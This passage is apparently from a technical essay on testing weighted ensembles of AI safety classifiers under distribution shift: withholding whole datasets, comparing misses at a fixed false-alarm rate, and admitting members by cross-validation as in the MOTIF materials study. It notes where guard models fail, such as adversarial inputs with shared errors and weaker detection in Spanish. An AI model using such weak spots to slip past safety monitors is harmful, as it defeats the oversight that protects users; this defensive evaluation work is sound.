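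The second classifier may also be weaker on unfamiliar inputs. GPT-4o mini recognised 41 of the 49 prompts as harmful in English but only 31 in Spanish. People who choose inputs deliberately can cause errors that several classifiers share, so the overlap in errors measured on ordinary traffic may understate the overlap on those inputs.

### A fair test of a weighting scheme

A test under distribution shift should withhold whole datasets from every step that uses data, including training the gate, fitting temperatures and choosing thresholds. On six datasets with official test sets, Fomin found that withholding the whole dataset lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points compared with the official test. Closely related datasets should be withheld together, and Fomin merged two that used identical system prompts. Developers often can't find out what a commercial guard model was trained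 on, so a new or private dataset is safer than a well-known benchmark.

The scheme needs at least three comparisons. Equal weights show whether adapting the weights helps at all, and the best single member shows whether the ensemble is worthwhile. Evaluators should choose that member on the training datasets, because choosing it on the test data would give it the benefit of hindsight. The oracle gate shows how much selection could gain. If $e$ is an error rate, the scheme's share of the possible gain is

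$$\frac{e_{\text{equal}} - e_{\text{scheme}}}{e_{\text{equal}} - e_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

In the earlier three-member example, a one-point improvement over the majority vote is about a third of the possible gain if the members share errors on 10% of inputs, but only about a tenth if all their errors are independent.

Evaluators should compare misses at the same false-alarm rate, which the HeteroGuard comparison did not do. They can set each scheme's threshold so that it flags 1% of the same harmless inputs, then count how many unsafe inputs it misses. With 1,000 harmless inputs, this threshold would depend on only ten false alarms, so the test needs several thousand of them. If a withheld dataset contains only unsafe inputs, evaluators have to add withheld harmless inputs to measure false alarms. A second result with the threshold fixed before the test is also useful, since a shift may raise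 false alarms as well as misses.

Evaluations should report results separately for each kind of shift, such as a new language, a new topic or a damaged input. Faulkner and colleagues gave each withheld dataset equal weight in their averages, which stops a large dataset from dominating. But an average can still hide a dataset on which the weighting scheme does worse than weighting the classifiers equally.

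### Admitting only members that help

The same kind of test can decide which members belong in an ensemble. Jang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *MOTIF*, developed such a rule in materials science, where they predict an electronic property of crystals called the bandgap. A language model proposes up to nine ways to group the training materials, and each grouping leads to its own predictor. The system then withholds one group at a time, trains on the others and averages the errors on the withheld groups. It admits predictor $k$ only if

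$$\mathrm{CV}_k < \mathrm{CV}_{\text{base}},$$

where $\mathrm{CV}$ is this average error and "base" is a standard model. The final prediction is the median of the admitted predictors. If the system admits none, it uses the standard model.

In tests on six withheld families of materials, the average error fell from 0.122 to 0.111 electronvolts. An oracle that chose the best predictor for each family reached 0.100, so the rule achieved half the possible reduction. The error fell on four families and rose on two, in one case from 0.105 to 0.119. A predictor that reduces error on withheld training groups can therefore still increase it on a new family.

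The baseline for a safety ensemble could be an equally weighted committee of classifiers A, B and C. The table gives invented miss rates at a fixed false-alarm rate after adding either candidate D or candidate E.

| Withheld dataset | A, B and C | With D added | With E added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| New language | 30% | 22% | 34% |
| Agent records | 20% | 21% | 14% |
| Everyday prompts | 6% | 6% | 6% |
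| Average | 17.0% | 14.5% | 15.0% |

A rule based on the average admits both candidates, but E makes the committee worse in the new language. A developer who expects that shift might reject E or give it weight only on other inputs. Unlike MOTIF, which compares each predictor with the baseline on its own, this version tests the whole committee. This is better for safety classifiers because a member with poor overall accuracy may catch harmful inputs that all the others miss.

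The datasets used to decide admission can't also be used for the final test. If a developer tries 20 candidates on four datasets, some will probably look helpful by chance. Jang and colleagues avoid this by deciding admission using only the training data and keeping another family of materials for the test. A safety team would also need at least one dataset that wasn't used to choose the members or their weights.
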